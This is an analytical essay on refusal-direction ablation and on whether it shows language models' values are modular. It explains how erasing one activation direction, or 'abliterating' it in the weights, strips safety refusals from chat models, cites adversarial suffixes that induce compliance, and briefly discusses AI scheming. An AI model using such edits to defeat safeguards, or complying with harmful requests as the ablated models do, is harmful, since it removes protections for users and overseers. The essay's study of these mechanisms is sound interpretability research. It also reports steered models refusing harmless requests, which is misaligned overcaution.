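# What removing a single refusal direction shows about whether language models' values are modular

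## Refusal, activation directions and the idea of modular values

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Most chat models decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers call this refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that many open chat models largely stop refusing, but keep most of their measured abilities, when someone erases one direction from their internal activations. A model's values seem most visible in its refusals. If one small edit can remove refusal, then perhaps a model's values are separate parts that a developer could add or remove one at a time. Whether that follows depends partly on further experiments and partly on what "value" and "modular" mean, since people use both words in several senses.

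### From base model to chat model

A language model starts out as a base model, which its developers train on an enormous body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The resulting model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, notes that the original GPT-3 often responded to a plain factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. A base model also has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Given the title page of a manual on defrauding one's employer, it will probably write the manual, because that is how such a document continues.

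Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. Millière describes two components of this process. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample prompts paired with good responses. In preference fine-tuning, human or machine raters compare several responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. A developer who wants the model to refuse to help with embezzlement includes such requests in the prompts, with examples or ratings that favour a polite refusal.

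The Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model family, which makes it possible to compare the sizes of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by two shorter stages of base training. Post-training then consists of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses this recipe, lists about 2.1 million examples for the fine-tuning stage and about 150,000 pairs for the preference stage. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the fine-tuning examples, or about half a percent.

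The change in conduct is large all the same. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the version after supervised fine-tuning 3.0%, and the final Instruct model 3.9%. (The base model did not refuse the other 61%. A rambling continuation that gives no real help also counts as safe.)

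### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the network design behind these models, represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, producing a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea of the residual stream.

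Since all the layers share one stream, an early layer can leave information in it for a later one. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write features into small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them. The text just before the reply matters a good deal for refusal. Chat software wraps the user's message in fixed markers, and Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal at the markers after the message, which are the last thing the model processes before it starts to answer.

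A vector of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions. If so, the activations for a request about embezzlement would lie some distance along each of the directions for money, employment and crime. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) sets out a simple formal version, in which the whole vector is the sum of parts along such directions.

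Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on many inputs that have some property and many that lack it, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. For the refusal direction, one group contains harmful requests and the other contains harmless ones. Researchers can then measure how far an activation lies along the direction, or change the activation along it and observe the effect on the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example of the second use, in which amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet pushed its text towards the bridge.

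The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, looks false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week, which some models represent in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has plenty of support, but as the survey points out, evidence about one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models. Finding a direction for refusal therefore does not justify assuming there is one for honesty.

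Researchers can also misname what a network represents. The survey describes an experiment on a network trained on games of Othello, in which researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the board from the activations. The probe was only 62–75% accurate at identifying black and white stones, but 99% accurate at identifying "my" stones and "your" stones. The activations contained the information, but under a description the researchers had not first thought of. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what their direction does, and allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no neat name.

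Directional ablation subtracts the part of the residual stream that lies along a chosen direction, at every layer and every token, so that the model can't represent anything along that direction while it runs. "Abliteration" makes the same change permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model can write along the refusal direction. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) traces this popular name to a 2024 recipe by Maxime Labonne.

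### Behaviour, disposition, value and moral knowledge

Suppose a payroll clerk asks a chat model to help her embezzle from her employer, and the model declines.

A refusal is one instance of behaviour, and we can infer very little about its cause from it. A filter that blocked every message containing the word "embezzle" would produce the same refusal, but it would also block an auditor asking how to catch a clerk who embezzles.

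A disposition is a stable tendency to act or judge in a certain way across many situations. The model has one if it refuses the clerk however she phrases the request, and also refuses her colleague with the padded expense claims. Millière describes harmlessness as a disposition to avoid outputs that may directly or indirectly do harm. He thinks current training produces only shallow versions of it. He argues that teaching a model to refuse a question about building bombs typically carries over to missiles, but not to unfamiliar cases in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Dispositions don't have to involve refusal, though. Fafuła uses the word for a model's inclinations (how willing it is to take risks, how optimistic or decisive it is) and complains that most benchmarks measure capability instead.

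A value is a more demanding kind of disposition, since it ranks outcomes or actions as better or worse and guides conduct in varied situations, including the many in which nobody has asked for anything improper. If the model valued the safety of the employer's money, the clerk's request would be only one of the situations in which this showed. The model would also flag a duplicate payment unprompted if it were in charge of the company's accounts, and it would count the risk of fraud against the looser of two purchasing procedures if asked to choose between them. Because a value can favour helping as well as declining, the model might answer the auditor's question in great detail to protect the money.

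Some philosophers will want more than this before they say a model has values. Millière observes that having moral values might require beliefs, desires, intentions or self-awareness, which current models plausibly lack, and frames alignment in purely behavioural terms to avoid that dispute. We can discuss modularity without settling it, because anyone who holds the stricter view can read "value" as shorthand for the broad pattern of behaviour.

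A model may also know what people call right or wrong. It may answer correctly that most people regard embezzlement as wrong, and even how wrong. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had models and people rate short sentences on a scale from −10 (very wrong) to +10 (very virtuous), with items such as selling counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. For three of the models whose ratings they examined closely, the correlation with the human ratings ran from .91 to .98. Cho and colleagues describe what they measure as a representation of value. This report calls it moral knowledge instead, because embezzlers generally know that people condemn embezzlement and embezzle anyway.

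Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, draws a related distinction within the models themselves between moral comprehension (telling moral content from neutral content), moral judgment (approving or disapproving) and the decision to refuse. Comprehension and judgment are both closer to knowledge than to values, because a model can give a correct verdict whenever asked without the verdict affecting anything else it does.

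A model can have some of these without the others. One model might help the clerk and, when she asks, tell her that her scheme is theft. It has the knowledge but doesn't refuse. Another might refuse her every time, but book invoices for goods that never arrived when it runs the accounts itself and has a quarterly target to meet. That model has a robust disposition to refuse without the corresponding value. Its exchange with the clerk would look the same as one with a model that cared whether money was stolen.

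### What "modular" can mean

Loosely, a part of a system is modular if someone can remove or change it while the rest keeps working as before. Whether the rest works as before depends on what one checks.

The least demanding version is about abilities. After the edit, the model drafts the clerk's scheme and can still do arithmetic, write code and pass the exams it passed before. Standard benchmarks test these abilities directly.

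A stronger version of the modularity claim is that removing refusal leaves the model's other values intact. The model would now help someone rob an employer, but it would still be as honest with its users and as careful with private medical records as before. Tests of ability cannot establish this, because a model could lose a value and keep its abilities, just as a bookkeeper who stopped caring about honesty could still add.

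"Modular" can also be a claim about location: some compact set of weights holds the thing, and an engineer could point to it.

A system can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. An edit could leave every exam score unchanged but make the model more likely to lie. An edit could also remove an ability while leaving other values intact. Suppose the model's stance against embezzlement depended on its concept of ownership, and an edit erased that concept. The model would lose the stance and could no longer keep accounts or answer a question about contract law, but its honesty and discretion might survive.

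Location is independent of both. To remove the single refusal direction permanently, Arditi and colleagues alter every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the embedding matrices and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks in every layer. Many components can write to the same direction, and this edit blocks them all without identifying which ones produce refusal. Refusal could therefore be removed cleanly even if the weights that produce it were scattered throughout the network. Conversely, one small group of weights might serve both refusal and several other functions. Refusal would then have a definite location, but disabling those weights would also impair the other functions.

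### Three readings of the ablation result

Everyone in this dispute can accept that the edited model helps the clerk. They disagree about what has changed inside it, and therefore about how it would behave when she isn't asking for help. Counting refusals is not enough to decide between these interpretations.

According to the modular-values reading, the model had something like a concern not to assist wrongdoing, the refusal direction carried that value, and ablation removed it and left the rest intact. On this reading, the model helps the clerk because the theft no longer counts against her request. If that is right, values are separable parts, and developers might hope to find and adjust others in the same way. Arditi and colleagues do not claim this much. When they write that their method "surgically disables refusal", the side effects they have in mind are losses of capability.

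On the gate reading, ablation removed only a late switch between answering and declining, and left whatever values the model had in place. The model still registers the clerk's plan as theft, but this no longer leads it to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson states the mechanism most clearly, arguing that post-training builds a thin "refusal gate" that responds to a cue of harm but not to most of what the model represents about morality. The causal evidence for this comes from one model, Olmo 3, and Reblitz-Richardson reports that Meta's Llama does not fit the pattern. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, similarly argue that judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it are distinct inside the model.

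On the entangled reading, refusal shares machinery with other dispositions, so removing it changes them too. The edited model helps the clerk, but it may also approve a riskier loan or express less doubt about a forecast. Fafuła defends a version of this view, on which abliteration can leave a model's abilities intact and still turn it into "a different decision-maker". (Cho and colleagues use "value entanglement" differently, to describe a model's confusion of moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as good grammar.) On the entangled reading, the clerk's request is a poor place to look for damage, because helping her is the only change the edit was meant to make.

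## What removing one component can and cannot show

The modular-values reading depends on an inference from an experiment to a claim about how a model works. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a chat model refuses a harmful request, the refusal expresses a value, such as a concern not to assist wrongdoing.
2. Erasing one direction from the model's activations stops it refusing.
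3. The model keeps its other abilities after the edit.
4. So the value was a separable part of the model, and the edit removed it.

The ablation experiments are evidence that removing the direction stops refusal and leaves the model's abilities intact, but not that refusal expressed a value. A model can refuse reliably without having the corresponding value, so anyone who claims that refusal expressed one needs evidence of the same concern outside the model's refusals.

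The claim that one edit stops refusal has the best support, though the edit removes a single direction at many places in the network. The claim that the model keeps its abilities also has decent support, at least for the abilities that standard benchmarks measure, but those benchmarks don't measure whether its other values survived.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the edit might have cut a link between the value and the reply and left the value itself intact. Two small invented networks show how this could happen.

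### Two toy networks

A hypothetical "gate network" scores every request from 0 to 1 on three things: how much somebody else stands to lose, how illegal the plan is, and how much deceit it involves. It adds the scores and declines if the total exceeds 1. A payroll clerk's request for help embezzling scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, for a total of 2.4, so the network declines. An auditor's request for help catching embezzlers scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0, for a total of 0.2, so the network answers.

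The gate network also chooses between purchasing procedures, scoring each by the money it saves minus the loss it exposes people to. A loose procedure with savings of 0.5 and a loss of 0.8 scores −0.3. A strict one with savings of 0.1 and a loss of 0.2 scores −0.1, so the network picks the strict procedure.

Now a researcher sets the total to zero for every request. Zero is below 1, so the network helps the clerk. Her request still scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and the network still picks the strict procedure, because that decision uses the loss score directly, not the total. The network no longer refuses, but it still computes all the scores on which its refusals were based.

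The concern network has only the loss score. It declines whenever that score exceeds 0.5 and chooses purchasing procedures in the same way. Before any edit, it treats the clerk, the auditor and the two procedures as the gate network does. If a researcher erases the loss score, the concern network also helps the clerk. But the loose procedure now scores 0.5 and the strict one 0.1, so the network picks the loose one.

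Suppose both networks can also add up a column of invoices, using separate machinery. An experimenter who tested only refusals and arithmetic would get identical results from the two networks, before and after the edits. The experimenter would have to test the purchasing decision to discover that one network had lost its concern about other people's losses.

The concern network fits the modular-values reading if the loss score feeds only decisions that a concern about losses should affect. If the same score also set how much doubt the network expressed about a sales forecast, erasing the score would make the network sound more confident in its forecasts, and the entangled reading would describe it better. The two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, because caution about a risky loan, for instance, is partly a concern about loss.

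Both examples assume that the researcher erases the right quantity. Real experiments usually erase a difference between averages, which may contain more than the gate. In the gate network, the three scores and the total are (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 2.4) for the clerk and (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.2) for the auditor, so the difference is (0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 2.2). Erasing everything along that direction changes the clerk's numbers to roughly (0.04, 0.03, −0.06, 0.00). This erases the three considerations along with the total, because they rose together in the examples. If a real model's other dispositions change after ablation, refusal may share mechanisms with them, or the erased direction may have matched the gate poorly.

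### The limits of lesion evidence

Neuroscientists have long studied brains by observing what stops working after damage to one part, which they call a lesion. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this method on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call this last finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple functions, such as part of an addition, and are not specific to any game.

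Refusal tests and capability benchmarks are like two of the games in Jonas and Kording's chip experiment. An edit that stops refusal without lowering benchmark scores has disabled something that refusal needs and the benchmarks don't. This could be a value, but it could also be a running total, a threshold or a cue for starting an apology. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. For refusal, the nearest equivalent is to test recognition of harm, moral judgment and conduct separately.

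The analogy is limited because researchers find the refusal direction by comparing meaningful groups of inputs, which gives them more reason to attach a meaningful label to it than to a randomly chosen transistor. Still, the chip example shows that a selective effect alone isn't enough to justify the label.

A direction can also be a bottleneck for information without being where the model stores it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody. The correct completion is "Mary". Earlier work had found four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that write a signal into the residual stream indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to find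 the other name and copy it.

Makelov and colleagues found a single direction that carries this signal. They used interchange patching, which copies part of the activations from one input into the run on another. When they copied the value along this direction from a sentence with the names swapped, the model chose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. The direction mainly affects where later heads attend. The name itself is represented elsewhere, so an experimenter who erased the direction and saw the model fail would be wrong to conclude that the model no longer represented "Mary". The failure also wouldn't show which of the four heads had written the signal.

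An edit can even produce the expected behaviour through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. For an input *x*, *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*, and the output is 2*b* + *c*. Nothing reads *a*, and *b* is always zero, so *c* does all the work. Now erase the direction that mixes *a* and *b* equally. With an input of 1, the hidden numbers go from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output becomes 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The signal seems to have gone, but *c* still holds it. (Their own worked case is patching. Erasure is the same as patching in the value from an input of zero.)

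Makelov and colleagues concede that in such a small network the labels depend partly on the choice of axes, but they found the same problem in GPT-2 Small. Patching a whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, by 8%. Patching one direction inside that layer cut the preference by 46.7%, which would be odd if the layer normally carried the signal. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect anything downstream, the effect fell to 13.5%. On the same check, the effect of patching the direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. They therefore think edits to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion. That is reassuring about refusal ablation, which edits the residual stream, but it doesn't show whether the direction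 carries a value or a decision based on one.

Networks can also compensate for damage. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive parts of a language model became active after researchers ablated another part. A disposition that survives refusal ablation might therefore have relied on the refusal direction before the ablation and on other components afterward, which makes an unchanged score weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

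Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions partly by how little each one changed the model's answers to harmless requests. The chosen direction's mild effect on those answers is therefore partly a result of the search. This doesn't undermine the claim that such a direction exists, but it makes the mild effect weak evidence of how separate refusal is in general. Tests of something that played no part in the search, such as the model's risk preferences, are more informative.

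### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when a patient with brain damage loses one ability but keeps another. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the standard worry about such cases to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. If damage to the temporal lobes impairs discrimination by sight but not by touch, the two may depend on different parts of the brain, or sight may be more vulnerable to that damage. Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who showed the reverse pattern, so that the two cases together would make a double dissociation.

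Reading disorders are a well-known example. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a patient, KT, who could read all the regular and invented words he was given but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers took these two cases as evidence that people have one system for applying spelling rules and another for recognising whole words.

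Refusal ablation, as Arditi and colleagues first reported it, is a single dissociation, in which the model stops refusing but keeps its abilities. A quite plausible explanation is that refusal is more vulnerable to disruption than those abilities are. Whether to refuse may depend on one choice at the start of a reply, which a modest change could reverse, while a long calculation might tolerate the loss of one dimension out of thousands.

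A double dissociation between refusal and values would need two edits. After one, the model would help the clerk embezzle but would still flag duplicate payments and prefer the strict purchasing procedure. After the other, it would decline to help her but would no longer flag duplicate payments. That would be good evidence that refusal and the model's concern about theft are separate, which favours the gate reading and counts against the claim that ablating refusal removes the value. To show that values are separable from one another, researchers would need a different pair of edits, for example one that damaged honesty but spared discretion with medical records, and one that did the opposite.

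Even a double dissociation wouldn't prove that a system is modular. Bullinaria reports that Tim Shallice's 1988 book lists systems without separate modules that can produce double dissociations when damaged, including overlapping processing regions and coupled systems. Shallice also warns about resource artefacts. If two tasks use the same resource in different ways, mild damage may hurt one task more and severe damage the other. Two patients with different amounts of damage may then seem to have lost different modules.

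Experiments on artificial networks added to the doubts. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words in a damaged network. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations from a network with a single mechanism. They argued that these were the tails of a bell curve, because with enough lesions, some will happen to hurt one task and some the other. Bullinaria is more sympathetic to the traditional inference. He argues that fully distributed networks generally produce only single dissociations after controlling for small network size and word frequency, though he allows an exception for double dissociations between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

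Juola and Plunkett's point applies directly to activation edits. A researcher who tried hundreds of directions and reported the two most selective ones could produce a double dissociation by luck, so the dissociation would need to appear again on fresh tests. Repeating each edit at several strengths would help rule out a resource artefact.

Davies argues, rightly it seems, that a double dissociation supports separate modules by inference to the best explanation, as evidence supports theories elsewhere in science, rather than by deduction. Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, adds that even a single dissociation can strongly constrain theories if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. The ablation result rules out a model in which refusal depends so thoroughly on general competence that nobody could remove refusal without wrecking competence.

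Language models also have an advantage over patients as research subjects, because a researcher can make both edits to copies of the same model. Neuropsychologists must assume that different people's minds had the same structure before injury.

### The dispute over goal slots

Shortly before the refusal result, researchers were arguing about whether an AI's goals would occupy a replaceable part. The argument arose over scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, observed that some analyses treat a model as a "goal-achieving engine" with a separate "goal slot". On this view, replacing the goal in the slot would make the engine switch smoothly to pursuing the new one.

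Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote that passage and reject the view it describes. They argue that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They also borrow an argument from Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, that an engine able to serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal and forgo the shortcuts that goal allows. Many reinforcement-learning systems take such shortcuts. As Millidge notes, they learn which actions to take without planning each time, so a policy learned for one reward may do very badly under another.

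Belrose and Pope also doubt that a component resembling a goal would determine what the system pursues. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, has a classifier estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Although the classifier looks like the planner's objective, what the planner does also depends on the proposals. With enough of them, it would select plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating. If someone deleted the classifier, most of the planner's apparent concern for patients might survive, because the language model would still tend to propose sensible operations.

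Most of the published replies concern the essay's main target, an argument about how many possible goals would lead to scheming, but some discuss goals themselves. Matthew Barnett replied that we can expect AIs that robustly pursue goals without a strong theory of inner goals, since people will build such systems on purpose. Belrose answered that she and Pope hadn't meant to deny that some AIs would be well described as having goals. Carlsmith objected that explicit goals help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a flight to New York because she wants to go there and can represent how the flight gets her there. He thinks an AI that reasoned about its goals as strategically as people do would have goals in a fairly full sense.

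These replies are compatible with much of the argument that training disfavours separate values, because a goal can be real and explain behaviour without occupying a replaceable part. But that argument is a prediction about training and doesn't rest on measurements inside chat models. Millidge also describes complete separation as one end of a trade-off, which leaves room for partial separation where it takes few extra resources. Refusal looks like a good candidate for partial separation, since the same yes-or-no decision comes up across topics.

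Ablation could at most remove a value. To show that one value can be swapped for another, a researcher would have to install a different value and find that the model uses its existing skills to serve it in many situations. Belrose and Pope offer a useful test for the weaker claim that an edit removed a value. They hold that an agent's goals can't change without a change in its behaviour in some possible scenario. By that standard, anyone who thinks ablation removed a value should be able to name situations other than harmful requests in which the edited model acts differently.

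Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, is a separate claim from modularity. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Stuart Armstrong's version, that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". This is a claim about which agents are possible, and it can be true whether or not their values are modular. Two equally capable models could have opposite goals even if, in each of them, those goals ran through every layer and nobody could extract them. An ablated model that still does well on capability tests but helps with embezzlement is at most one more example of a possible combination of intelligence and goals.

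### What the three readings predict

If an ablated model still recognises harms such as theft, that fits both the gate reading and the modular-values reading, because a model can recognise a harm without giving it any weight. The two readings differ on what the model would do when nobody is asking it for help, as in the purchasing decision.

A fair test of whether removing the refusal direction changes unrelated dispositions compares it with a random-direction control, which is the same edit made along a random direction of matched size. The control is needed because almost any disturbance might change a model's behavior a little. Editing other value-related directions tests whether values can be separated from one another. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior spreads to other behavior, also tests this. The gate reading is a claim about refusal and doesn't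 settle whether values can be separated.

| What researchers test | Modular-values reading | Gate reading | Entangled reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | May survive as knowledge | Survives | May weaken, if it shares machinery with refusal |
| Moral judgment when someone asks for it | Verdicts may survive, but wrongdoing no longer counts in the model's own choices | Verdicts survive and can still guide choices other than refusal | Verdicts may shift along with other dispositions |
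| Choices involving wrongdoing when nobody asks for help | The model becomes indifferent to the wrongdoing | No change | Change, possibly in unexpected directions |
| Unrelated dispositions, such as appetite for risk | No change beyond the random-direction control | No change beyond the random-direction control | Change beyond the random-direction control |
| Edits to other value-related directions | Each edit changes one value across many situations and spares the rest | No prediction about whether other values separate; refusal changes only if the edit alters what the gate reads | Each edit changes several dispositions at once, perhaps including refusal |

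## Experiments that remove or induce refusal with one direction

Arditi and colleagues provide the main evidence that one edit can stop a model refusing and leave its abilities intact. They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). Some developers taught their models to refuse mainly through example responses, and others relied on preference comparisons. A result that appears in all 13 models is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

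### Turning refusal off and on

For each model, Arditi and colleagues took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The resulting vector's direction is the way the two averages differ, and its length is how far apart they are. They computed such vectors at many places in the network and kept one per model.

In the first experiment, they erased the chosen direction while each model responded to 100 harmful requests about topics such as fraud, malware, harassment and privacy. The unedited models refused nearly all of the requests, and the edited models refused far fewer. For Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier labeled safe fell from 97% to 15%.

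They used two measures because either one alone can mislead. When they asked an edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round, a reply with neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. In response to another request, an edited Qwen 72B said it could not help with illegal activities, then outlined the steps anyway. Replies like the flat-Earth one probably account for some of the gap between 1% and 15%.

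The second experiment used 100 harmless requests. Adding the vector to the models' activations made the models start refusing them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list verbs in the present continuous, on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. What the direction represents is still largely open, as the yoga reply shows. The added vector may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it may only have forced a refusal, after which the model wrote the kind of explanation that usually follows one. Telling these apart requires a separate measure of how the model represents a request's harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues think they have found.

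The edit affects something that comes before the choice of words, rather than just stopping the model from writing its stock refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the final layers, where erasing one might suppress particular words. They also asked an edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a refusal sentence, and it did so word for word.

When asked which of five requests it should accept, the same edited model accepted a detective story and a list of Paris attractions, and rejected an explicit erotic story, an explanation of how to make a Molotov cocktail and a racist manifesto. The unedited model sorted them the same way, but the edited model's reasons had become incoherent. It rejected the Molotov cocktail request because "it's not a request for a creative response". One question to one model is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can still say which requests it should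 refuse after it has stopped refusing them.

Erasing a direction is an artificial intervention, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such interventions can work through routes a network doesn't normally use. Arditi and colleagues have some evidence that refusal normally does use this direction. Appending certain strings of gibberish to a harmful request gets a chat model to comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally write most strongly along the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the gibberish. Nobody had edited the activations, so the change came through the model's own processing of its input, though the test covered only one string in one small model.

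Later studies have largely reproduced the basic result. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, found that erasing one direction from a 320-billion-parameter model cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven benchmarks with no detected loss of capability, though the model still refused some requests in a few content categories. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove. After direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one.

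### What the edit does to an activation

Write *x* for the activation vector and *r* for the refusal direction, scaled to have length 1. Directional ablation replaces *x* with

*x′* = *x* − *r*(*r*·*x*)

The dot product *r*·*x* multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It measures how far *x* extends along *r*. Multiplying *r* by that number gives the part of *x* along the direction, which the formula subtracts from *x*.

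Suppose an activation had only three numbers instead of several thousand. Let *r* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the payroll clerk's request for help embezzling produce *x* = (2, 1, 3). Then:

- *r*·*x* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2
- *r*(*r*·*x*) = (1.2, 1.6, 0)
- *x′* = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6, 3 − 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

The new vector has no component along *r*, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. The third number hasn't changed, because the third number of *r* is 0.

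Now suppose the auditor's harmless request had already produced (0.8, −0.6, 3) before the edit. The edit doesn't change that vector, because it has no component along *r*. After the edit, the two requests have the same vector at this point in the network, so a later layer that relied on the difference between them can no longer get it from here. In a real model, the two requests would also differ in many other ways, and the edit would leave those differences in place.

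This also helps explain why erasing a direction does less damage than subtracting a fixed amount of it from every vector. Subtracting 2*r* would turn the clerk's vector into the same (0.8, −0.6, 3), but it would also push the auditor's vector to (−0.4, −2.2, 3), which may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Arditi and colleagues measured Llama-3 8B's error in predicting text it had written before any edit. The error was 0.195 without an edit, 0.213 with the direction erased, and 0.441 with the vector subtracted. The two edits stopped refusal about equally well.

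The permanent version of the edit changes the weights instead of editing the activations directly, but the two versions are mathematically equivalent. The residual stream is a sum, and removing the *r* part from a sum is the same as removing it from every term. Suppose the clerk's (2, 1, 3) was the sum of an initial vector (1, 0, 1) and one layer's contribution (1, 1, 2). Removing the *r* part from each gives (0.64, −0.48, 1) and (0.16, −0.12, 2), which add up to the same (0.8, −0.6, 3) as before. Since a matrix of weights produces each contribution, an editor can remove the *r* part from the matrix once instead of from its output every time. The next layer then receives the same input under either version, so the equivalence holds through the whole network.

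### What the edited models could still do

Arditi and colleagues ran each model through standard tests before and after the edit. MMLU consists of exam questions in many academic subjects, ARC of school science questions and GSM8K of arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. For the largest model in each family, the scores before and after were:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
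|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Scores in the first three columns barely change, and most of the changes are within noise. Across all 13 models, the average MMLU score falls by about half a point. The main exception is Qwen 7B, whose score on the arithmetic problems fell from 48.1 to 41.8, which is a real loss of ability.

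TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points and by about 3 on average. None of these drops is large, but a drop in every model is hard to attribute to chance.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA contains questions close to the kind models refuse, because some concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unedited Llama-3 8B replied that the government doesn't lie about this and that no conclusive evidence links UFOs to aliens. The edited version called it "the eternal question" and gave reasons a government might hide the truth, such as avoiding panic.

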